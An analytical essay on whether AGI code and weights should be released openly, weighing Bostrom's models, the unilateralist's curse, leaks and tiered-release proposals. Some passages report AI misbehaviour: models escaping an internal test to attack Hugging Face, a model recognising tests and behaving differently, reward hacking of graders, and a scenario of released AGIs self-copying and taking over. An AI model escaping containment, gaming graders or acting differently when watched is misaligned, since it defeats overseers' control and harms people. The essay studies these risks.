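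Some advocates of openness would profit if computing power, rather than code, were the scarce resource. Jensen Huang, one of the best-known current supporters of open models, heads NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. Bostrom explains that a company can gain by giving away one product if that raises demand for another, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells technical support. Free AGI code would be worth little without chips, which NVIDIA would still be selling. Goertzel has a different interest, since he leads two of the projects that would benefit if open AGI won support. The argument for release may still be right, but these interests are a reason to ask whether its supporters would also share whatever remains scarce once the code is free.

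### If one last insight decides

The world may already have enough compute for AGI and lack only an idea. Bostrom argues that openness would then help small groups, and he uses a simple model to show why.

In the model, building AGI requires *k* key ideas, each of which arrives independently at a rate of *r* per researcher-year. A researcher working alone for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who share everything finds a given idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find them all, a ratio that grows exponentially with the number of ideas still missing.

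Suppose a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea in the time available (*ry* = 0.1), and compare that person with a group of ten.

| Ideas still missing | One researcher succeeds | At least one of ten separate researchers succeeds | A group of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 63% |

If every project works in secret, each must find all five ideas for itself, and the group of ten is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as one researcher. If four of the ideas are already public, it is less than seven times as likely. Ten people working separately are then as likely to produce a winner as the group is, and any of them could be the winner.

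Open code may not prevent a small group from taking control, although some people support it for that reason. The group that finds the last idea needed for AGI can keep it secret while using everything that others have published. If its AGI can then improve itself quickly, a short period of secrecy may be enough to put the group far ahead.

Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic. It leaves out differences in talent and treats compute as something everyone already has. He thinks openness would tend to strengthen existing powers if hardware is the bottleneck, and might weaken them if the bottleneck is a final algorithm. In 2017 he thought it unclear which would be true, so he did not conclude that openness favours small groups overall. The cost of training frontier models since then suggests that compute matters a lot, although a much more efficient algorithm could still change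 that.

### How advocates can answer

Advocates can argue for releasing AGI code without promising that everyone will end up equally powerful. Musk said he wanted to prevent anyone from having sole control, and that aim is met if several governments and many companies have AGI, even if some are much stronger than others. Bostrom himself says that people have a reason to favour openness if they would rather have existing governments, elites and ordinary people in charge, in proportion to their current power, than whichever laboratory happened to succeed. This argument suits people who trust existing institutions better than it suits Goertzel, who distrusts elites in general.

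Advocates could also use an argument from Bostrom. If AGI made the world enormously rich, moving from nothing to a small share would matter far more to most people than moving from a small share to a large one. Public code could secure that small share for many people who would otherwise depend on a monopolist's generosity. I find this the best answer to the point about compute, but it assumes that stronger powers would let weaker ones keep what they have. A state with vastly more compute could still take land, money or computers from people who had a copy of the code.

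Public code may also protect against a government that wants AGI for itself. Bostrom thinks openness about science and code could make nationalisation less likely, because development would be spread across many places and officials would find less secret material to seize. Publishing information about capabilities could have the opposite effect, since it would show a government when and where to intervene.

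Developers could in principle solve the problem of the last insight by publishing their work until AGI is complete. According to Bostrom, developers who expect to share in the gains even if a rival finishes first also have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed, and may cooperate more readily. But, as he points out, a developer that can stop publishing at the critical moment has not credibly committed itself to sharing AGI. Ordinary open-source licences would not solve this, because even those that require people to share their changes generally exempt anyone who runs a modified program privately.

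People could still lose control of AGI altogether. Eiras and colleagues expect a balance of power to reduce existential risk, and many AGIs might restrain any that went wrong. Bostrom doubts this, since competition among humans did not help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AGIs built from the same public code might also share the same flaw and fail together. Bostrom adds that a balance between AGIs might not last without a state strong enough to enforce the law.

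Open code therefore protects better against a person who controls an AGI than against an AGI that nobody controls. The strength of the power argument depends heavily on which danger is greater, and AGI researchers disagreed about that when asked.

### What AGI researchers thought in 2009

For *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 people who attended a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. Eleven worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Most of the others led or worked in research organisations and companies, and one was a patent lawyer. All but four were doing AI research.

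Participants in the survey considered three possible creators of the first AGI to pass a Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to be mistaken for a person: an open-source project, the United States military and a private company focused on profit. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that they estimated the probability of a strongly negative outcome for humanity in each case.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a summary for a general magazine, reports that experts' opinions "diverged wildly". Four experts put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same figure for all three developers, so most thought the developer mattered, but they disagreed about which was most dangerous. Some worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it.

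The survey gives little support to the claim that open-source developers are the safest. Its sample was small, and AI Impacts notes that the conference's attendees were probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. One of the investigators, Ben Goertzel, was also leading an open-source AGI project at the time, although the lack of consensus does not suggest that the survey was designed to promote it. The question also compared types of developer, which is not quite the same as comparing public code with secret code, because a company can publish its code and an army can use code that volunteers wrote.

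The participants' views on money are relevant to Bostrom's two scenarios. According to AI Impacts, they changed their forecasts by only a few years when asked to imagine AGI research receiving $100 billion a year, though a typing error meant that some saw a figure of $1 billion. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated researchers, and some feared that so much money would slow the field down. They were describing a world in which whoever has one last insight gets AGI. Today's leading AI companies have instead spent enormous sums on compute, and so far this approach has produced far more capable systems than the small projects most of those researchers had in mind.

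## The case against releasing AGI code

Many opponents of release also fear an AGI monopoly. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to ensure that no single person, company or government can abuse the power of AGI. But he doubts that publishing the code and weights is a good way to prevent such abuse. Publication would also give the system to careless and malicious people, and the developer could not take it back if something went wrong.

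### Why nobody can recall a release

Anyone with a copy of a file can pass it on, and copies keep working if the developer deletes the original. On file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, people download pieces of a file from each other's computers, so a company or court has no central server to shut down.

The leaked weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread this way in 2023, after someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, CyberScoop reported. Two US senators, writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that anyone in the world could now get the model "without monitoring or oversight". They accepted that open models let more people find and fix faults and could stop a few companies from dominating AI, but they thought a company could respond to abuse better if it kept control of the model.

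Deleting a model within hours of its release can be too late to stop it from spreading. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it, and it was soon all over the internet.

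Copyright law did not help Anthropic much when it accidentally leaked some of its own code in March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the leak included about 500,000 lines of code for Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write software, but no model weights. People had copied the code across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

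Jenkins (2026) reports in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* that, after the leak, Anthropic's copyright notices temporarily disabled 8,100 repositories (online project folders), many of them legitimate, before the company narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies. Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language. That version was still online a month later, and no court had decided whether it infringed Anthropic's copyright. So even if Anthropic had removed every exact copy, people would have kept what they learned from reading the code. Weights are much harder to rewrite than code, but anyone with an exact copy doesn't need to rewrite them.

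The leak is also a reason not to rely on secrecy. Anthropic wanted to keep this code private and failed, and Nolan reports that an early version of the same tool had leaked in February 2025. Withholding code therefore achieves little without much better security, which Bengio also calls for.

A developer that withholds a system can still publish it next year, but it cannot undo a release. If another year of testing might reveal a serious danger, even a developer that expects the release to go well has some reason to wait. Advocates of openness can reply that secrecy may also be irreversible if it gives one group time to become dominant. They can also point out that old models matter less over time. The original LLaMA is still available, but a fraudster would now choose a much better model.

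### AGI as an invasive species

Copies of an AGI might become more dangerous with time. In AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, compares a released AGI to the cane toad and the kudzu vine, species that people introduced to places with few defences against them and then found extremely hard to remove. Aguirre was responding to Zuckerberg's 2024 statement that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and to the same aim announced by representatives of DeepSeek a year later.

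Aguirre argues that once an AGI that can do most expert work without supervision becomes public, whether through release, leak or theft, some users will strip out its safeguards. Some copies will then pursue goals that conflict with other people's interests, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computers and ability. An AGI could earn money, rent servers to run more copies of itself, and improve its own design. Meanwhile, companies and governments would let the AGI make more and more of their decisions because it decided faster and better. Aguirre expects people to call for stronger regulation only when human institutions can no longer change course quickly.

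Aguirre thinks it "virtually inevitable" that a widely released AGI would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. His argument doesn't support a conclusion nearly that strong. Each step is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Also, an invasive species does well because little resists it, whereas an AGI would depend, at least at first, on computers that people own and can switch off. Open-weight models have been spreading for years without taking over, although Aguirre could answer that they could not yet support themselves.

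Most of the argument also applies to an AGI that a company tries to keep private and fails to contain. Aguirre accepts this and concludes that nobody should build AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. People who think someone will build it anyway still have to decide whether publication makes the danger worse.

### One careless user among thousands

Public release could end in disaster even if nearly everyone who downloaded the system used it responsibly. Suppose 1,000 people or organisations each hold a copy of an AGI, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them causes one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

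If each of *n* holders of the code has a small probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or approximately 1 − e^(−*np*). This chance therefore depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of disasters.

| Chance that a given holder causes a disaster | 10 holders | 1,000 holders | 100,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
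| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Making each holder a hundred times safer does not reduce the total risk if a hundred times as many people then hold the system. The total risk also grows over time. If the 0.1% risk per holder is yearly, the total risk from 100 holders reaches 63% in ten years, and a developer that regretted the release could not stop the risk from growing by withdrawing the code.

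The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. A few holders who want to do harm might account for nearly all the risk. Bengio worries about a small minority who would welcome AI overlords and might deliberately give an AGI the goal of preserving itself. A developer can try to exclude such people if it chooses its customers, but not if it publishes the code. Punishment may not deter them either. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found misuse of open-weight models particularly hard to prevent and trace.

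Careful organisations make mistakes too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had escaped an internal test and carried out the attack. The attack was not a catastrophe, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely one is. But if a leading laboratory can lose control of a model during a test, 0.1% may be optimistic for ordinary users of a more powerful system.

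The incident also shows that keeping an AGI closed would not eliminate the risk. Fifty holders who each have a 0.1% chance of abusing it are about as dangerous together as one holder with a 5% chance. Sharing AGI with fifty careful organisations might therefore be safer than leaving it with a monopolist who was likely to abuse it. This argument is harder to apply to public release, because the developer cannot limit how many people get the code or require them to be careful.

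The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the published system has a flaw that gives each holder a 1% chance of triggering a disaster, and that nobody can trigger one without the flaw. Each holder's overall risk is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one disaster among 1,000 holders falls from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of disasters is still one, because about ten holders would trigger a disaster if the flaw exists. Humanity would be better off with the shared flaw if one disaster would destroy it, and perhaps worse off if it could survive one disaster but not ten at once.

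### Copies that share a flaw

Publishing code makes a shared flaw more likely. Bostrom expects laboratories to use the same code and algorithms if these are public, instead of inventing their own. Openness could therefore produce more AGIs with less variety among them, and he considers its overall effect on diversity unclear. AGIs that are not individually flawed could also cause trouble when they interact. Even very simple programs can do this, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in American share prices.

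Some supporters of open AGI expect "good AIs" to defeat "bad AIs" because most people are good. Bengio replies that an owner's good intentions do not guarantee that an AGI will behave well. He also doubts that a well-behaved majority would always win, since a few rogue AIs could choose an attack that is hard to defend against, such as an engineered disease.

According to Bostrom, many similar AIs could keep each other in check only if giving them different goals were enough to make them safe and no AI or coalition were strong enough to seize control. They might then compete to serve people, much as companies do. But he suggests that without a state to enforce the law, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win. And if having many AIs helps, a single developer could build them all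 and keep them evenly matched.

The attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence for the advocates. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credits Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 with containing the OpenAI agent. So an open model can help stop a closed one. But because the two models came from different companies, the case is weak evidence that copies of a single system would restrain each other.

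### The most optimistic developer decides

When several developers could each publish AGI code, one developer's misjudgement is enough to release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, the group will act too often. This is because the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for all. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. A landowner named Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

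The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction has probably paid too much, at least in the opinion of the other bidders.

In the mathematical version, *N* developers consider an action whose true value is *V*. Each estimates this value with an independent random error, and *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors. If *V* is negative, each developer mistakenly judges it to be positive with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the same formula as for careless holders. The table gives results for a true value of −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The action is then clearly harmful, but errors large enough to make it look beneficial are common.

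| Developers able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. Adding developers makes their average estimate more accurate but the highest estimate less accurate, and the highest estimate determines whether the code is released. The same reasoning applies inside a company where any employee could leak the weights.

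Publishing an AGI fits the model well because a single release makes the system public permanently. Developers also have few common rules to restrain them. *Beyond the Binary*, a survey of open-weight AI in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation follow a "principle of conformity" and become just reluctant enough to act alone that the group's bias disappears. The group could hold a vote or defer to existing law. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. Developers who cannot communicate could each require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one example where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each developer should act only if their estimate of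 the initiative's value is above 0.54 when there are two developers, or about 1 when there are four.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that collective action need not suffer from the unilateralist's curse, since people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree that perfectly rational people could avoid the curse, but doubt that real people could do the necessary calculations.

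Other critics defend acting alone, as in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a difficult example for their principle, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a fair vote might have included outsiders, who could have supported Ellsberg. They also think the curse could have done some good in the past by offsetting other pressures that made people too obedient.

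AI developers may face such an offsetting pressure, because they can usually make more money by keeping their best models closed. They also read much of the same research, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and the table probably overstates the problem. The curse is also no reason to think that releasing AGI would be harmful. If release is beneficial, someone will probably do it and everyone will gain. The argument is most useful to a developer that wants to publish when its equally well-informed rivals do not, because their disagreement is evidence that the developer is mistaken.

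### Getting many holders to agree

Some dangers can be avoided only if every holder of an AGI follows the same rule, such as never using it to design a certain weapon. If each holder independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 95% for five holders, 37% for 100, and 0.004% for 1,000.

Bostrom's main example is a future technology that makes destruction much easier than protection. If many independent groups have it, one of them will eventually use it, by accident, in war or for blackmail. Preventing this might require what he calls a singleton, a world order in which a single agency at the top can settle major global problems. He thinks a singleton may be easier to establish if only a few actors have advanced AI at first.

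In his second example, nobody intends any harm. Owners of digital workers, which might have a welfare of their own, would have a strong incentive to keep copying them until another copy earned only enough to pay for its hardware and electricity. A country could pass laws to protect the workers, but their owners could quickly move the software elsewhere. Bostrom and colleagues see the same problem with national laws in general, because the country that thinks most favourably of an action is the most likely to allow it.

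The compliance figures may understate likely compliance with a treaty, because governments would negotiate on behalf of everyone under their laws. A more serious objection is that an authority strong enough to bind everyone could also oppress everyone. Bostrom says that such an authority, which he calls a singleton, could represent many people's wishes or serve a narrow group. People who support open code because they distrust elites may welcome the difficulty of creating one. Opponents of release have to show that a singleton, or an agreement that does the same job, would be safer than having nobody in charge.

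### The comparison with a dangerous virus

Bengio compares publishing the algorithms and parameters of an AGI at or above human level to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He writes that anyone who thinks the sequence obviously shouldn't be published should think twice about publishing the AGI. He calls the question painful and credits open science with great progress. At the time of writing, he thought that open-sourcing AI might still do more good than harm to safety, because it helped academic researchers and the systems did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He wants democratic governments, not company heads, to decide when openness has become too dangerous.

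Critics have answered that scientists do publish such sequences. The US National Institutes of Health gives everyone access to the genome of variola major, the virus that causes the deadlier form of smallpox. Anyone who uses Bengio's comparison must therefore argue that publishing the smallpox genome was a mistake, or explain why publishing an AGI would be worse.

Some scientists think it was a mistake to publish. An institution's decision to publish something is only weak evidence that it was right to, and biologists have not always favoured openness. Bostrom and colleagues recall that a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two studies that some people thought could help to make biological weapons.

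Critics who cite the public smallpox genome as a reassuring precedent need to show that whatever has made it safe would also protect people from a public AGI. Making the virus from its sequence would take a laboratory, materials and considerable skill. These obstacles are not absolute, since researchers chemically synthesized infectious poliovirus in 2002 without a natural virus to copy. But there is also a vaccine against smallpox, and nobody has an equivalent for an AGI that escapes control.

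Bengio's side needs to show that an AGI would be dangerous enough to compare with a deadly virus, and that people could easily turn the published material into a working system. The second point is easier to show for weights or a hand-written AGI, which are ready to run and so are more like a live virus sample than a genome sequence. The training code for a neural network is much more like the genome, because a user still has to train the model. The smallpox precedent therefore gives some support to publishing training code, but very little to publishing an AGI's weights.

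An AGI could also make the published smallpox genome more dangerous by giving people the laboratory skills they now lack. Someone could therefore believe that publishing the genome was safe at the time and still oppose publishing an AGI that would help people use it.

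## The case for releasing some things, to some people, at some times

A developer can publish its safety methods but not its weights, let vetted scientists study a model that the public cannot download, or delay a release until it has finished testing. People who favour such conditions don't want a few companies to keep AGI to themselves, but they accept that nobody can undo a mistaken release. They would base the decision on what the developer would release, who would get it and how dangerous it would be at the time. How well this works depends largely on who makes that judgement and what happens to a developer that ignores it.

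| Proposal | Who decides | Test | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety work and goals, keep capabilities private | The developer | Whether the safety work reveals too much about how to build the system | It loses some public trust |
| Staged and gated release | The developer, guided by shared standards | A risk assessment that covers what users could turn the model into | Governments could fine it, deny it a licence or make it liable for harm |
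| Regulated source | A public regulator | Whether an organisation meets published standards of conduct | It gets none of the shared code, and perhaps no permission to operate |
| Tiered release | AI safety institutes set thresholds, and developers apply them | Evidence that a release is safe enough, given the model's abilities | Governments would have to enforce the standard |

### Publishing safety work but not capabilities

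Bostrom thought partial openness was desirable if it let outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A project can allow both without publishing a working system. A safety method also protects people best when every developer uses it, so its inventor has little reason to want rivals to lack it.

However, some safety methods also make a system more capable. Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 on automatically graded tasks and, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, trusted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and failed an untouched or unfinished one. Such checks make it harder for a model to earn rewards by cheating. They also make the model a better programmer, because training then rewards only work that succeeds. A rival that reads about the method gets both benefits, so a developer that wants to share only safety work may have to leave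 out some of the most useful parts.

A company can disclose a lot about a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (April 2026) reported that the model, Muse Spark, would be closed, unlike Meta's earlier ones. Meta still published some of the model's test results. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had never seen a model recognise tests as tests so often. Meta followed up and found that this had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

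Meta had been less forthcoming about Llama 4, whose weights it published in 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published no assessment of that release against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit it to publishing one. So a company can publish a model's weights and say little about its safety, or withhold the weights and say a lot. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a company can also stop disclosing results when they become embarrassing.

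### Serving the aims of open source in other ways

Seger and colleagues considered three benefits people hope to gain from open-source AI, which are outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control, and looked for a less risky way to get each. To allow outside evaluation, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer approved scientists and auditors a research interface that lets them examine the model more deeply than customers can. To speed up progress, it can organise secure collaborations and tailor access for companies that build on the model. To widen control, it can give more people a say in decisions about how AI develops.

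Their test for publishing weights is stricter than an ordinary safety test because it has to consider what someone could turn the model into by fine-tuning it. Refusing to help with a weapon may be enough for a hosted model to pass, but a downloadable model should pass only if it would still be acceptably safe after someone had trained the refusals away.

A model that fails this test does not have to stay private forever. Seger and colleagues say that some models will be too risky to open-source "at least initially", but may become safe to release as society grows more resilient and safeguards improve. They want standards detailed enough to cover different combinations of components, since the risk of publishing one component depends on what else is public.

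The substitutes for open release work better for some aims than for others. An auditor needs deep access to a model but seldom needs to own a copy. Gated access is least useful for preventing a concentration of power. Someone who fears the developer's power needs their own copy, because the developer can end a researcher's access or ignore the people it consults. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, called preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models.

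### Sharing code among inspected organisations

A proposal called regulated source tries to spread power without releasing the code to the public. A publicly accountable regulator would set standards for organisations that want to use AI in certain ways. Any organisation that met the standards could see the others' code, and the regulator could require it to share its own. No organisation in the scheme would then gain much by racing ahead alone.

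The nearest existing model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. But the agency does not make companies share their inventions with each other. A regulator under regulated source would also need that power, and the proposal doesn't explain how the regulator would get it or how it would penalize companies that refused.

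Critics object that this would be more centralised than today's closed development, in which anyone may write a program and keep it private without permission. Defenders reply that more groups would have the best code than do now. Both could be right, depending on how strict the regulator's requirements were. If only three companies could afford to meet them, the regulator would have created a cartel. Defenders suggest putting academics and civil society groups on the regulator's board alongside officials, and letting rejected applicants sue.

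Leaks are a more basic problem. Suppose, for illustration, that ten organisations hold the code and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak within ten years is then about 87%, so code shared among a few organisations could quickly become available to everyone.

| Organisations with a copy | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within five years |
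|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 33% | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | Almost 100% |

The first LLaMA model leaked much sooner than this. A regulator could reduce the risk of a leak by letting members work with the code on a few secure computers instead of taking copies home. Members would then have to rely on whoever ran those computers, which would restore some of the dependence that sharing was meant to end.

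### Tiers of release

Özcan and colleagues propose making models open in proportion to their demonstrated safety. Under their scheme, anyone could still download most models. If a frontier model exceeded a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its medical data. Other people could experiment with a model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that does not expose the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

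They want AI safety institutes to set the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long to write. A developer might have to present a safety case, which makes precise claims about a system and supports them with evidence and argument. Specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry would help write the tests. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty already has a scientific board that does similar work, regularly reviewing new developments in chemistry.

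Specialists may disagree, though. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create such a weapon without considerable human expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND examined general language models and was much more worried about how fast they were improving. An institute could easily set a different threshold depending on which report it relied on.

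Without a common threshold, one developer's caution may achieve little. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was outscoring Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not measure help with weapons, as Özcan and colleagues acknowledge. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody had required DeepSeek to check.

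Licences are a poor substitute for enforcement. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. Özcan and colleagues therefore assign enforcement to governments and security agencies, although at the time of writing developers could ignore most safety standards for open weights without penalty.

### Delaying a release or altering the model

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners would get access in controlled environments under a tiered programme. Other customers could pay to use the model on Z.ai's servers, with safeguards against malicious requests. Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3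 Flash, while the large model's weights were still private.

The full weights followed on 28 August, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). In eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of the research group Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying weights.

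It is hard to tell whether the tests could have stopped the release. A review can do that only if the developer is prepared to miss the planned date. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it had the results, chose its own testers and judged the outcome itself. *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, acknowledges that hacking ability grew faster than the company expected and gives many benchmark scores, but includes no findings from the two-week review.

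A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous before publishing it. Özcan and colleagues discuss machine unlearning, a family of methods for erasing dangerous knowledge after training. Unlearning is harder for a user to remove than a filter, which can be deleted. But someone could restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on similar material. Hacking skill is also hard to erase cleanly, because much of it is ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

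Other methods aim to stop users from altering a model in harmful ways. One, Tampering Attack Resistance, adds defences meant to survive attempts to remove them. Another, Deep-Lock, might encrypt the weights so that only people with a key could modify the model. Özcan and colleagues consider all these methods promising but immature. Encryption would also let the developer decide who may change the model, a power that many advocates of openness want to take away from developers.

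### How OpenAI and Meta changed their policies

OpenAI released less as its models improved. After promising wide distribution in 2015, it released GPT-2 in stages, offered GPT-3 through a programming interface, and has kept the weights of its best models private since. Seger and colleagues attribute such restrictions at large laboratories to competition as well as fear of misuse. Stronger models are both more dangerous and more profitable, so we can't tell from OpenAI's growing secrecy which motive mattered more.

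In 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course. It planned a new open-weight model and promised to test it under its Preparedness Framework, an internal procedure for judging risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It then postponed the release, citing safety, and published the gpt-oss models that August. Özcan and colleagues thought the postponement might set an important precedent, though no outside body supervised the tests. OpenAI had at least shown that it was willing to delay a release, unlike Z.ai a year later.

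By August 2026 OpenAI had something like a tiered system of its own. Anyone could download gpt-oss or pay to use stronger models, but organisations had to register before using the ones most capable of exploiting security flaws. Anthropic also required registration for its models most capable of hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these lasting restrictions with Z.ai's temporary one.

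Meta's policy followed capability much less closely. Zuckerberg promised in 2024 to open-source AGI, and Meta published Llama 4 the next year, but it kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Four months later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a set of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

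Meta kept the promise on 15 October, when it published the weights as Muse Spark Open, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The model has 816 billion parameters. It is released under Meta's own licence, according to the listing for Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a repackaged version that people can run on their own computers.

Meta closed Muse Spark but published a later version six months afterwards, which suggests that danger was not its only reason for closing the first. Zuckerberg said Meta published the later version because a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and because American open models should beat Chinese ones. Nolan suggests that Meta may also have wanted to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

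A better safety argument for the change is that the release added less danger in October than it would have in April, because people could by then download GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta claimed only to have the best American open model. But if every developer measures the danger of its release against what is already public, a series of small steps can make very dangerous systems public without anyone having approved the total increase in danger.

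### What a few months are worth

Critics of conditional release can say that it only postpones the inevitable. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, and Z.ai's precaution added only two weeks. If closed models with similar skills had already given defenders four months' warning, those two weeks lengthened it by about a tenth.

Even a short delay can be useful if people have a specific job to finish. eWeek reports that Z.ai's public ledger lists 2,436 security flaws that the company's models found in 269 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many such projects and could hardly fix everything in two weeks, but they might fix the worst flaws in four months. A developer could therefore promise to publish once the worst flaws were fixed, instead of on a fixed date. People would find it harder to plan around this kind of delay, and a slow maintainer could hold up a release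 that many people wanted.

The argument about months is also weaker for AGI than for a hacking tool. If AGI could improve itself quickly, a few months might be enough to find a serious flaw in its design before thousands of people had copies. They might also be enough for the developer to gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, so a delay that does more for safety may also give more power to whoever already has the system.

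### Who gains from setting the test

Z.ai's licence shows how a safety condition can favour the company that sets it. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes a new clause that requires some companies to pass a security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. It covers companies that host models for customers and, together with their affiliates, have more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Li Zixuan of Z.ai described the requirement more narrowly, saying it applies when such a company offers GLM-5.3 to outside customers.

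Google and Amazon, which both make competing models, are far above the threshold, while a criminal with a few rented servers is far below it. The clause has some safety value, since a large host could put the model within reach of millions of people, and a review might ensure proper filters. But it gives Z.ai a say over its biggest potential rivals and does nothing about the people most likely to ignore a licence.

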